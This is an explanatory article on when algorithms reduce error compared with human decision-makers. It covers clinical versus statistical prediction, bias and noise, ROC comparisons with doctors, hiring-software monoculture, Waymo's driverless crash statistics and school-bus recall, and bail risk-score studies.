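# When replacing human decision-makers with algorithms reduces error, and when it does not

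## How human and algorithmic errors are compared

Many decisions about people rest on a prediction. A judge setting bail estimates whether the defendant will come back to court, a radiologist estimates whether a shadow on a mammogram is cancer, and a loan officer estimates whether the borrower will repay. Since the 1950s, psychologists and statisticians have tested whether fixed procedures, commonly called algorithms, make such predictions better than professionals do. Computers now run these procedures, which range from a table of points that a clerk could add up by hand to a language model, which is software that has learned from a very large body of text and answers in ordinary prose.

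A list of an algorithm's mistakes does not show whether anyone should stop using it, because people make mistakes too. *Algorithm v. Algorithm* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) applies this point to government agencies. Officials who reject an algorithm because it is opaque or prejudiced keep the existing human process, which can also be opaque and unfair. People tire, forget and carry racial prejudices, and the groups they work in are prone to groupthink and free riding. Coglianese and Lai call the routines of courts and agencies "human algorithms", using the word more broadly than usual. They want officials to judge, for each use, whether the digital process would do demonstrably better than the status quo.

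The test does not favour machines by default. In *Digital Versus Human Algorithms*, a shorter essay in The Regulatory Review, the same two lawyers set two preconditions. The agency must state its goal precisely enough to measure success, and it must hold relevant, up-to-date data. "The best outcome for the child", for example, is not precise enough. The agency must then test the algorithm against the existing process, comparing delay as well as accuracy. As an example of delay, the essay cites a backlog of as many as 35 million tax returns at the US Internal Revenue Service in early 2022.

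In *Want Less-Biased Decisions?*, Miller (2018) complained that critics of algorithms rarely ask how well an organisation would do without them. He described five cases in which an algorithm did better than people: mortgage underwriting, the screening of applicants at a software company, bail in New York City, calls to a child-protection agency, and the choice of company directors. In his reading, the algorithm was biased in all five cases but people were more biased, and both accuracy and fairness improved. However, Miller selected these cases, so they don't show how often algorithms do better. In the bail and boardroom cases, researchers ran the algorithm only on past records, so the results of letting it make the decisions were still unknown. Bail records also show outcomes only for the defendants whom judges released.

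Miller's critics agree that people are biased, but their main objection is that he left out how organisations use people and algorithms. Algorithms are cheap, which is much of their appeal, so organisations tend to run them on far more cases and repeat the same bias in each. Managers who believe the output is objective see little need for an appeals process, which would also reduce the savings. Staff may not feel able to overrule the output even when they have the formal power to do so. Comparing a person alone with an algorithm alone also leaves out every arrangement that combines them. These objections do not contradict the studies Miller cites, but they can reverse the conclusion. For example, an algorithm that makes half as many errors per case as a caseworker still produces five times as many errors if the agency runs it on ten times as many families.

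### Clinical and statistical prediction

The systematic comparison of human and algorithmic errors began with the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Many of the algorithms in the book only counted the factors for and against a diagnosis, according to Behavioral Scientist's *Simple Heuristics That Make Algorithms Smart*, and the most elaborate were regressions probably calculated by hand.

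The dispute over clinical and mechanical prediction was about how to combine facts. In *Comparative efficiency of informal (subjective, impressionistic) and formal (mechanical, algorithmic) prediction procedures*, Grove and Meehl define the clinical method as informal contemplation, sometimes with a case conference, and the mechanical method as a formal procedure such as an equation. They concluded from 136 studies that the mechanical method was almost never worse. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), found that the mechanical method was about 10% more accurate on average across studies of human health and behaviour. According to Behavioral Scientist, the algorithm did better in 63 of those studies, the experts did better in 8, and the two tied in 65.

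People quote two figures from this result. The algorithm did at least as well as humans in 94% of the studies (128 of 136) and better in 46%. When the two tie, the algorithm is a good choice if it is quicker or cheaper, but switching to it does not reduce error. Most of the studies also covered stable conditions with at least some data to learn from, and Behavioral Scientist leaves open whether human rules of thumb do better where the environment changes.

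### Bias and noise

Much of the advantage of a paper tally comes from its consistency. In one study described in Behavioral Scientist, nine radiologists judged on separate occasions whether the same gastric ulcers were malignant, and they contradicted themselves about 20% of the time. When experienced software professionals estimated the effort for the same task twice, their estimates differed by as much as 71%. Such unwanted variation between judgments of the same or equivalent cases is called noise.

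Bias is error that tends in one direction. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, illustrate it with a team at a shooting arcade whose shots cluster away from the bull's-eye, so that an onlooker could guess where the next one will land. The law-review essay *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence* points out that they use the word in its statistical sense, not as a synonym for social discrimination. The two senses overlap. If a lender's estimates are too low for one group of borrowers and too high for another, the errors may cancel out across all borrowers but still consistently disadvantage the first group. An algorithm can learn this kind of bias from its data. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, notes that algorithms avoid the mental shortcuts behind many human biases but can perpetuate discrimination when it has shaped their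 inputs or the outcome they predict.

For judgments on a numerical scale the two kinds of error add up in a simple way. Kahneman, a psychologist who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, gives the formula for total error:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Here bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors around that average. Suppose an insurance adjuster values a series of equivalent losses, and half of her figures are $1,000 too low and half are $7,000 too high. In thousands of dollars, her bias is 3 and her noise is 4. Her mean squared error is the average of 1 and 49, which is 25, and this equals the square of her bias plus the square of her noise (9 + 16). An algorithm that always overvalues the loss by $4,000 has a larger bias but no noise, so its mean squared error is lower, at 16.

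The algorithm has the lower error by this measure, but it always errs in the same direction. Over 1,000 claims it costs the insurer $4 million in overpayments, against about $3 million for the adjuster, some of whose errors offset one another. Averaging the figures of three adjusters with the same bias and unrelated noise gives a score of 9 + 16/3, or about 14.3, which is lower than the algorithm's. However, once somebody notices that the algorithm is always 4 too high, subtracting 4 removes its error entirely, while no such correction exists for the adjuster's noise.

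The formula also explains a surprising older finding that statistical models of how particular experts decide usually did better than the experts themselves. In one study, models of clinical psychologists outperformed most of those psychologists at telling psychotic from neurotic patients. A perfect model of the adjuster would keep her bias of 3 but not her noise, so it would score 9.

Noise is easier to measure than bias, since it takes only two judgments of the same case, whereas bias requires the right answer. Relihan, in *Should algorithms be in the driver's seat?*, quotes Kahneman as saying that algorithms "don't have noise", meaning that they give the same output when given the same problem twice. That is true of a points table but less true of algorithms in general, because firms experiment with deployed algorithms and some behave non-deterministically, as Hedden and Raghavan (2026)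 observe in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. Consistency also doesn't guarantee small errors. An algorithm that overvalues every house fire by 4 and undervalues every flood by 4 has no noise and an average error of zero, but all its answers are wrong. The formula therefore has to run separately for each kind of case before anyone averages the results.

*Signal failure*, Prospect's critical review of the book *Noise*, raises a more basic objection to inferring error from disagreement. Two judges who pass different sentences for the same crime may disagree about what punishment is for. Calling the difference noise assumes that a single correct sentence exists. Assuming a single correct answer is safer for a biopsy, where a laboratory can determine the result.

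### From error rates to harm

Most of the decisions at issue are yes or no: operate, jail, hire, investigate. A false positive is then acting on a case that did not warrant it, and a false negative is failing to act on one that did. Researchers turn the counts into rates:

false positive rate (FPR) = false positives ÷ all cases that did not warrant action

true positive rate (TPR) = correct positives ÷ all cases that did

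The false negative rate is 1 − TPR. Doctors call the true positive rate sensitivity, and 1 − FPR specificity.

Which decision-maker does less harm depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, as well as on their true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR). If 100 of 10,000 people have a disease, a doctor with a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.10 misses 20 of the sick and raises 990 false alarms. An algorithm with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.20 misses 10 and raises 1,980. The doctor makes fewer errors in total, 1,010 against 1,990. But the algorithm has 10 fewer misses and 990 more false alarms, so it does less harm if one miss is worse than 99 false alarms. Whether it is worse depends on the disease and on what a false alarm puts a healthy person through. Comparing these harms requires a value judgement as well as statistics, and two hospitals might reasonably choose differently.

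It also matters whether errors fall repeatedly on the same people. Hedden and Raghavan retell Kyle Behm's story from Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction*. Employers kept rejecting him, and he eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down for a mental health condition. By contrast, an applicant rejected by one prejudiced manager can still try other employers.

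Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, measured how often hiring software recommends against the same applicant for every position they apply to. They used records from pymetrics, a vendor whose software scores applicants on how they play a set of online games, covering 3.4 million applicants and 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Among applicants to ten positions, the software recommended against 4% for all ten. The average rejection rate was 41.8%, and ten unrelated decisions at that rate would reject roughly one applicant in 6,000 for all ten positions (0.418 to the tenth power). The paper uses a more careful baseline, built from each position's own rejection rate, and the observed figure exceeds it at every number of applications. The rejections overlap because the vendor stores an applicant's game results and reuses them for 330 days, so different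 models score the same performance.

The comparison was with a field experiment by Kline and colleagues, who sent some 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants whom every employer rejected was about what would be expected if employers decided independently. Some of those companies probably also used screening software from various vendors, so the comparison is between one vendor and many rather than between software and people. The pymetrics records show correlated rejections, but they contain no measure of who would have done the job well, so it is unknown how many of the rejections were errors.

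Hedden and Raghavan doubt that a shared algorithm shuts out more people. Employers have a certain number of jobs to fill, and a firm whose first choice has gone elsewhere hires the next candidate on its list. With three candidates, two jobs and rankings drawn at random, a given candidate has a one in three chance of ending up without a job, whether the firms share an algorithm (2 of the 6 possible rankings) or each has its own (12 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings). Their argument concerns jobs that firms fill wholly by ranking, where the number of candidates left without a job is fixed in advance. It does not carry over to decisions without a quota, such as whether a mammogram shows cancer. A second reading that repeats the misses of the first finds no additional cancers, and votes add little when the voters share their mistakes.

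An error does less harm if someone can reverse it, but a person must suspect an error before appealing, and a secret scoring method makes that hard. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that firms and agencies sometimes cite trade secrecy, or the risk of applicants gaming the system, to hide poor decisions. They propose that regulators examine the error profile, meaning how error rates are distributed across groups, together with any imbalance between types of error. A strong imbalance would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the organisation would have to rebut. An organisation can publish these rates without revealing how its algorithm works.

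### Thresholds and the averaging trap

All these comparisons need a human benchmark, which is the error rate measured on comparable cases for the people the algorithm would replace. Researchers often get this benchmark wrong, usually in a way that favours the algorithm.

Any judge of risk, human or machine, can be thought of as giving each case a score and acting when the score passes a cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more true cases but raises more false alarms, which complicates comparisons between judges who use different cut-offs. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible cut-off. Better information lifts the whole curve, whereas a change in caution only moves the judge along it. Researchers summarise the curve by the area under it (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination.

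Doctors' true positive rates (TPR) and false positive rates (FPR) are commonly averaged into a single point, but a point below the machine's curve does not prove that the machine is more skilful, as Feng, Hong and colleagues (2024) show in *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms*. Suppose that a machine's curve is TPR = √FPR. One doctor is slow to call anything cancer and has an FPR of 0.04 and a TPR of 0.20. Another calls cancer readily and has an FPR of 0.64 and a TPR of 0.80. Both points lie on the curve, so the machine would do no better at either doctor's FPR. The doctors' average is an FPR of 0.34 and a TPR of 0.50. At that FPR the curve gives a TPR of about 0.58, so the machine appears to catch 8 more of every 100 cancers. The gap arises only because the average lies on the straight line between the two doctors' points, which runs below the bowed curve.

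The average still describes the service that patients receive. If a clinic assigns patients to these two readers at random, it catches only half of the cancers, while a machine with one fixed cut-off would catch 58% with the same number of false alarms. This improvement would come from removing the difference in how cautious the two readers are, so the clinic could achieve it without a machine if they agreed on a common cut-off.

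*Docs are ROCs* (Oakden-Rayner and Palmer, 2020) cites a systematic review which found that at least 70% of publications comparing AI with clinicians used simple averages of this sort. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer then reanalysed several famous comparisons by fitting a curve through the individual doctors. In a 2017 study by Esteva and colleagues, a program for classifying skin lesions had an AUC of 0.94, and the "average dermatologist" fell inside its curve. The curve fitted to the 22 dermatologists had an area of 0.97 (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 0.98), and only 4 of the 22 performed worse than the "average dermatologist". Oakden-Rayner and Palmer had to read most of the data points off published charts by eye, so the values are approximate.

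The correction does not always show that humans match the algorithm. In a study of pneumonia on chest X-rays with only four radiologists, the program had an AUC of 0.77 and the radiologists' fitted curve had an AUC of 0.73, with an interval from 0.66 to 0.83, which is too wide to tell which did better. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) avoids averaging by using a single radiologist's readings of a set of mammograms. The radiologist's AUC was 0.934, and the algorithm alone did better.

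Feng and colleagues avoid this problem on a larger scale by comparing each doctor separately with the algorithm's curve. Their data come from a free Chinese health check for couples planning a pregnancy, in which doctors flag those at risk of an abnormal birth. Among doctors with at least 300 diagnoses, the false positive rate averaged 0.236 with a standard deviation of 0.230, and some flagged almost everyone while others flagged almost nobody. The median doctor had only about 400 diagnoses on record, so a doctor could fall below the curve by chance, and the method accounts for this. At a 95% credibility level, the algorithm outperformed 46.1% of the doctors. When the researchers replaced those doctors' diagnoses with its recommendations in held-out data, the true positive rate rose by 46.6% and the false positive rate fell by 10.1%.

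For the other 53.9% of doctors, the data did not establish that the algorithm was better, but this does not mean that the doctors were better. The method also assumes that each doctor applies the same cut-off to every patient, so a doctor who deliberately uses a lower cut-off when a couple has more to lose would look like a poor predictor.

### Three separate questions

Measuring how well an algorithm predicts requires only its scores and the true outcomes, so a study can do it without including human decision-makers. In the Chinese data, the algorithm predicted moderately well, with an AUC slightly above 0.68.

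Testing whether an algorithm beats the people who now decide requires their error rates on comparable cases, with the thresholds handled properly. Even an excellent predictor can fail this test, as the skin-lesion program apparently did against dermatologists, while this algorithm, a moderate predictor, beat nearly half of the doctors.

Testing whether an algorithm improves people's decisions requires studying people who see its output and remain free to depart from it. Feng and colleagues list several studies in which doctors improved markedly with an algorithm's help and two from 2024 in which some doctors got worse. In a conversation reported by Relihan, Kahneman expected people to make the results worse, because they override the algorithm too often and rely on biased and noisy impressions when they do. He wanted the algorithm's decision to be final, but he made an exception for a bank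 employee who knows that an approved borrower has been arrested for fraud. This exception suggests judging an override by whether the person has relevant information that the algorithm lacks. An algorithm that performs worse than the staff on its own may still help them if it tends to be right on the cases they get wrong and they can tell which cases those are.

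## Driverless cars: removing the human driver

Companies already operate cars without human drivers in some American cities. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Most of the evidence on driverless safety concerns Waymo, because other companies do not publish how many miles their cars drive without a driver. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, explains in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that without those mileage figures, crash counts cannot be turned into rates and compared with those of human drivers.

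By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. On its safety page, Waymo puts their rate of crashes causing serious injury or death at 0.01 per million miles, against 0.21 for human drivers in the same places. That is 55 fewer crashes, a 95% reduction, which implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. There were 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury (0.67 against 3.77 per million miles). Waymo did these calculations itself, but from public data, and anyone can download the list of crashes and repeat them.

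### How Waymo builds the comparison

Waymo's crash data come from reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required from operators of automated cars since 2021. To calculate the human crash rate, Waymo uses police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates, including only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It then adjusts the human rate to match where its own cars drive, because dense districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones.

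The final step corrects for crashes that people never report. NHTSA estimates that police do not hear about 32% of injury crashes. Their records would then hold only 68 of every 100, so Waymo raises the recorded human injury rate by about 47%. This correction favors Waymo, but without it the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's cars would still have 74% fewer injury crashes. Waymo does not correct the human figures for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

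Waymo counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, and the choice of unit can reverse a comparison. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. If an analyst compared a fleet's crashed vehicles per mile with human drivers' crashes per mile, two-vehicle crashes like this one would make the fleet look twice as dangerous as it was.

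The improvement differs greatly between types of crash. For crashes with a reported injury, Waymo's figures include:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's cars | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% fewer |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% fewer |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |

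Replacing a car's human driver removes that driver's mistakes but not those of other drivers. Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of the injury crashes that Waymo's cars still have, and in most of them another vehicle ran into the Waymo. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the preprint behind the IIHS announcement, found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars, but the margin of error on that figure includes no difference.

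Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the mix of crash types across all American operators of automated cars, which requires no mileage data. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were struck about eight times as often as they struck another vehicle, whereas human-driven cars were struck and did the striking equally often. Jang accepts that this contrast would be exaggerated if driverless cars tended to brake abruptly and so caused people to hit them. However, the data show no sign of this, since the driverless cars in these crashes were no more likely than human-driven cars to be standing still at impact.

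### Checks by outsiders

Teoh and colleagues also tested the overall result with a different method. They read the reports of 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each one, ignoring the expensive sensors and the company name on the car. Only 22% of the 736 genuine crashes on public roads met that standard, even though the researchers counted every "maybe" as a yes. This method needs no estimate of how many crashes human drivers leave unreported, because it counts only the driverless-car crashes that are of the kind people do report.

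Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The researchers made subjective judgments about which reports to set aside, but the overall gap would disappear only if they had wrongly dismissed about 140 of the 308 driverless Waymo reports they excluded.

The two methods' results differ much more for San Francisco, where Teoh and colleagues found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes. They put the human injury-crash rate at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo uses 6.71. Correcting for unreported crashes would raise the lower figure to only about 1.87. Most of the remaining difference is probably geographical, since Teoh and colleagues covered the whole urban area and Waymo gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive. The size of the gain in San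 Francisco therefore depends heavily on how well that weighting works, but Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers under either estimate. Their rate there is 0.67 per million miles, including minor injuries that police might never record, which is 47% below the lower human rate.

Insurance claims offer another check, because they do not depend on what police record. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that property damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers and bodily injury claims were 92% lower.

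All of these results apply only to Waymo. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early driverless taxis in San Francisco with human Uber drivers, who had 15.5 crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate was 14.1, but it was based on about 14 crashes, too few to distinguish it from the human rate. Cars run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had about 59 crashes per million miles in pilot operation and 64 in commercial service. A city that approved driverless cars in general because of Waymo's record could also have admitted Cruise's cars, despite their much higher crash rate.

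### Which human, which roads

The human benchmark in these studies is everyone who drives in the area, including people who are drunk, texting or half asleep. Teoh and colleagues distinguish between how people drive on average and how well a person could drive, and regard both as fair comparisons. The average is the right benchmark for estimating how a city's crashes change when robotaxis replace a cross-section of its traffic, while a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a careful, sober friend needs to know how the robotaxi compares with a person driving well.

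Nobody has measured the injury-crash rate of sober, attentive drivers well, because no agency records how many miles people drive in that state. To match an 82% reduction, their rate would have to be less than a fifth of the average, so impaired and inattentive driving would have to account for at least 82% of all injury crashes. Careful drivers also get hit by other people, which limits how low their rate can go.

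Part of the advantage might come from the car itself, since new cars have features such as automatic emergency braking. The Swiss Re study therefore also compared driverless cars with recent models driven by people. The reductions shrank only slightly, to 86% for property damage and 90% for bodily injury.

A larger factor is that robotaxis travel empty on their way to passengers, so nobody inside can be hurt. In the police-reportable crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, 48% of the Waymo cars were empty. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the difference in how often crashes of driverless and human-driven cars injure somebody. Waymo replies that its figures count injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags inflate whether or not the seats are full. There were also 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle, so empty seats cannot explain most of the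 gain.

Waymo has too few freeway miles for a separate result, and both its analysis and that of Teoh and colleagues cover only ordinary streets. About 22% of the human crashes in the police records happened on interstates and freeways, where speeds are higher. The published reductions do not show how Waymo's cars would compare with human drivers on freeways or in snow, which is rare in the cities where Waymo now operates.

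When a driverless car encounters a situation it cannot interpret, it can request more information from a remote worker. The published crash rates therefore measure the software with this human support available. Federal crash reports do not distinguish between remote advice and remote driving, so outsiders cannot tell from them how much of the safety record depends on these workers.

### How many miles would settle the question of deaths

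Fatal crashes are so rare that a fleet can drive a very long way without learning much about them. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far. Suppose that a driverless car is exactly as deadly as a human driver, with *r* deaths per mile. The probability of driving *n* miles without a death is then about e^(−*rn*). To be 95% confident that the car is safer, testers need enough miles to push this probability down to 5%, which gives

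*n* ≈ 3 ÷ *r*

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the death rate for human drivers at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. To show that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would therefore need to travel at least 214 to 272 million miles, approximately, without a death. If one death occurred, the minimum would rise to between about 340 and 430 million miles. Kalra and Paddock's figure for driving without a death was 275 million miles.

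Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to this minimum, but the company reports deaths only as part of a category for serious injury or worse. It considers its mileage too small for a result on deaths alone. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the first 50 million miles, but this is weak evidence. Human-driven vehicles in the same areas were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, and at that rate an average driver would have had about a one in three chance of driving 50 million miles without a fatal crash.

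Small improvements take far longer to prove than large ones. By Kalra and Paddock's method, showing that a car's death rate is 20% lower than a human driver's takes roughly 11 billion miles. Waymo was driving a little over 4 million miles a week in mid-2026, and at that pace it would need about 50 years. For now, the argument that driverless cars reduce deaths relies on simulations and on data about serious injuries, which usually come from the same kinds of crash as deaths. In one simulation, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. However, a simulation cannot rule out a rare failure that its designers did not think to include.

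### The cost of waiting

If proof takes decades, somebody has to decide how safe a car must be before it is allowed on the road. Kalra and another RAND researcher, David Groves, argued in 2017 that waiting for a nearly perfect car would lead to more deaths. They modelled releasing cars only slightly safer than the average driver and waiting years for much safer ones, under many assumptions about how fast the technology would improve and spread. Early release usually saved more lives, because people keep dying in ordinary crashes during the wait and cars already in use improve with experience.

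Whether releasing driverless cars early saves lives overall depends on how it affects later progress. Suppose human driving kills 100 people a year in some region. Driverless cars that are 10% safer and do a tenth of the driving would save one life a year. Cars that are 90% safer and do half the driving would save 45. If early release brings the safer cars forward by one month, it saves nearly four extra lives, more than the early cars save in three years. But if a death involving an early car provokes a public reaction that delays the safer cars by a year, 45 people die whom those cars would have saved, more than the early cars would save in four decades.

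Both effects are plausible, and there is some evidence on the second. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues note that these two crashes were enough to damage public confidence and end the programmes involved. Waymo kept expanding after both, so the reaction mainly affected the companies whose cars had crashed.

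Another objection comes from Kalra's own earlier work. Early release requires a regulator to know that a car is slightly safer than a human driver, and establishing this for deaths takes billions of miles of driving. A regulator who admitted every car that seemed about 10% safer would also admit some that were more dangerous than a person. The argument for early release is strongest for a car with a large measured advantage on the roads where it already operates, such as Waymo's, and much weaker for an untested competitor.

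The model also compares death rates per mile, but cheap robotaxis could add miles. Teoh and colleagues warn that the extra traffic could shrink or even reverse the benefit. Whether crashes rise depends on how many of the robotaxis' miles replace human driving. If their crash rate is 80% lower, crashes rise only if they drive more than four new miles for every human mile they replace. If they replaced no human driving, any extra mile would add risk. Waymo is therefore wrong to reply that its service would have to increase total mileage by more than 80% before crashes rose.

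### One fault in every car

Waymo's cars run the same software, so a fault in it can appear in all of them at once, unlike a mistake one driver makes because she is tired. Waymo described one such fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). American drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. Waymo's cars stopped, or began to, but some then drove on while children might still have been crossing.

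The cause was a conflict between two sensible aims, waiting for school buses and not blocking buses or other priority vehicles. The second aim did no harm around school buses for a long time, but a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how Waymo's software predicted what other road users were about to do. The software then sometimes classified a car waiting behind a school bus as blocking it, and moved the car off. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and Waymo later counted 3,067 affected cars. By mid-November the cars had received 12 traffic citations for the fault, though none had hit anyone.

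NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reported that school officials in Austin had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing their buses. In one case, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and between 5 and 17 November the company repaired the fault the same way it had spread, by sending new software to every affected car. The new version gave staying stopped behind a school bus priority over getting out of the way. No car had to go to a garage, whereas the authorities have to warn, fine or retrain human drivers one at a time. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, claimed in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025) that the updates had made the cars better than human drivers around school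 buses.

Fixing every car at once helps only if the fix is right. A constant error, like that of the insurance algorithm, is easy to subtract, but engineers who change how a car weighs one aim against another may not foresee every situation where they conflict. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked, because most of the school-bus incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025. The repair may still have helped, since the later period was longer and NHTSA has not given rates per mile or per encounter with a bus. Waymo told Reuters, in *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), that its cars had received no citations since March. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass stopped school buses, but the recall report does not give that rate, so Peña's claim is hard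 to check.

A fault like this would barely affect Waymo's headline figures. The cars hit nobody, so the fault added nothing to the crash counts. Waymo also pools the miles driven on all its software releases, because each release has too few crashes for a reliable rate. The 82% reduction is an average over past versions, so the next update, which will also go to the whole fleet, could be less safe than the last.

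## Bail decisions: judges and risk scores

Researchers cannot count a judge's mistakes about bail the way they count car crashes, which leave a record whether a person or a computer was driving. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The judge can release the defendant on a promise to return, add conditions such as regular check-ins, or set cash bail, a sum the defendant must deposit before leaving jail. The judge bases the decision mainly on a prediction of whether the defendant, if released, would miss court or commit a new crime.

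Jailing somebody who would have done neither is a false positive, and releasing somebody who does either is a false negative. False positives can do lasting damage. People who wait in jail are more likely to plead guilty and to lose their jobs or homes, according to *NYC Judges Have a Tool to Help Them Rule on Pretrial Detention*, an interview in the New York news outlet Hell Gate.

### Outcomes missing from the records

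Court records show what released defendants did, but nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the outcome, or label, exists only for defendants whom a judge released. Assuming that a jailed defendant would have behaved like released defendants with the same age, charge and criminal record could understate his risk. The judge may have jailed him because of something the file omits, such as a threat he made in the courtroom, that makes him riskier than those released defendants.

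Assumptions about these missing outcomes can determine the result. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city. It considers two extremes, that all of the jailed defendants would have misbehaved if released and that none would have. Between these extremes, the share of judges who did worse than the city's algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

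Random assignment narrows the range of possible rates at which jailed defendants would have missed court. In many courts, judges hear whichever cases come in during their shift, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of 100 defendants and 12 of them miss court, while a lenient judge releases 90 of another 100 and 27 miss court. Ignoring chance differences between the groups, between 27 and 37 of every 100 defendants would miss court if all were released, depending on how many of the 10 people the lenient judge jailed would have done so. Subtracting the strict judge's 12 leaves 15 to 25 among the 40 people she jailed, a rate of 37.5% to 62.5%, compared with 20% for the people she released.

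A judge may also have aims that the algorithm ignores, which economists call omitted payoffs. She might release a risky 18-year-old because jail would harm him more than an older man, and an analyst who looked only at missed court dates would mistake her mercy for a bad prediction. She might also fear blame for a release that ends in violence, an incentive that the economist Alex Albright has studied. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out in their research review, *Man and Machine*, that the problem is smaller for bail than for sentencing. By law, the bail judges in the main studies could consider only what a defendant might do before trial, whereas a sentence also serves to punish and deter.

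### The New York simulation

The best-known comparison uses New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on these cases, using only information that judges had at the bail hearing. Their method builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The algorithm learned from the defendants whom judges had released and could then estimate the risk for any defendant.

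To compare the algorithm with judges at the same level of strictness, the researchers started from the decisions of lenient judges. In the example above, court records show how all 90 people released by the lenient judge behaved. An analyst can count the 30 with the highest risk scores as jailed, which leaves 60 free, as many as the strict judge released. If only 8 of those 60 missed court, against 12 of the strict judge's 60, the algorithm chose better, and the analyst did not have to guess how any jailed person would have behaved. This test somewhat favors the algorithm, because the lenient judge had already jailed the ten people she considered the worst risks.

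An algorithm that made every decision would not have that help. To simulate a full replacement, Kleinberg and colleagues also had to estimate outcomes for people whom even the most lenient judges jailed, so they repeated the calculation under several assumptions about what those judges had seen that was not in the records. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% with the same share of defendants in jail, or reduce the share in jail by up to 41.9% with no more crime. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court. The two figures are alternatives, so a city that chose the full reduction in jailing would get no reduction in crime.

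Both figures come from simulations, which assume that a court would follow the algorithm in every case.

The potential gain was large because judges had trouble with the riskiest defendants. They released fewer people as predicted risk rose, but the release rate levelled off near the top of the scale. Stricter judges could have jailed the next-riskiest defendants, but the extra people they jailed came from the whole range of risk. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people facing minor charges and to treat low-risk people facing serious charges as dangerous.

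Some of the judges' error was noise. Kleinberg and colleagues trained another model to predict the judges' decisions, and its choices led to less crime than the judges' did. As in the insurance adjuster example, the model reproduced the judges' bias without their noise.

Bail rulings can be inconsistent, especially between judges. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 22,361 misdemeanour cases in Harris County, Texas, heard by 21 magistrates, the junior judges who hold these bail hearings. In sets of similar cases, a magistrate's rulings matched each other 76% of the time but matched other magistrates' rulings only about 55% of the time.

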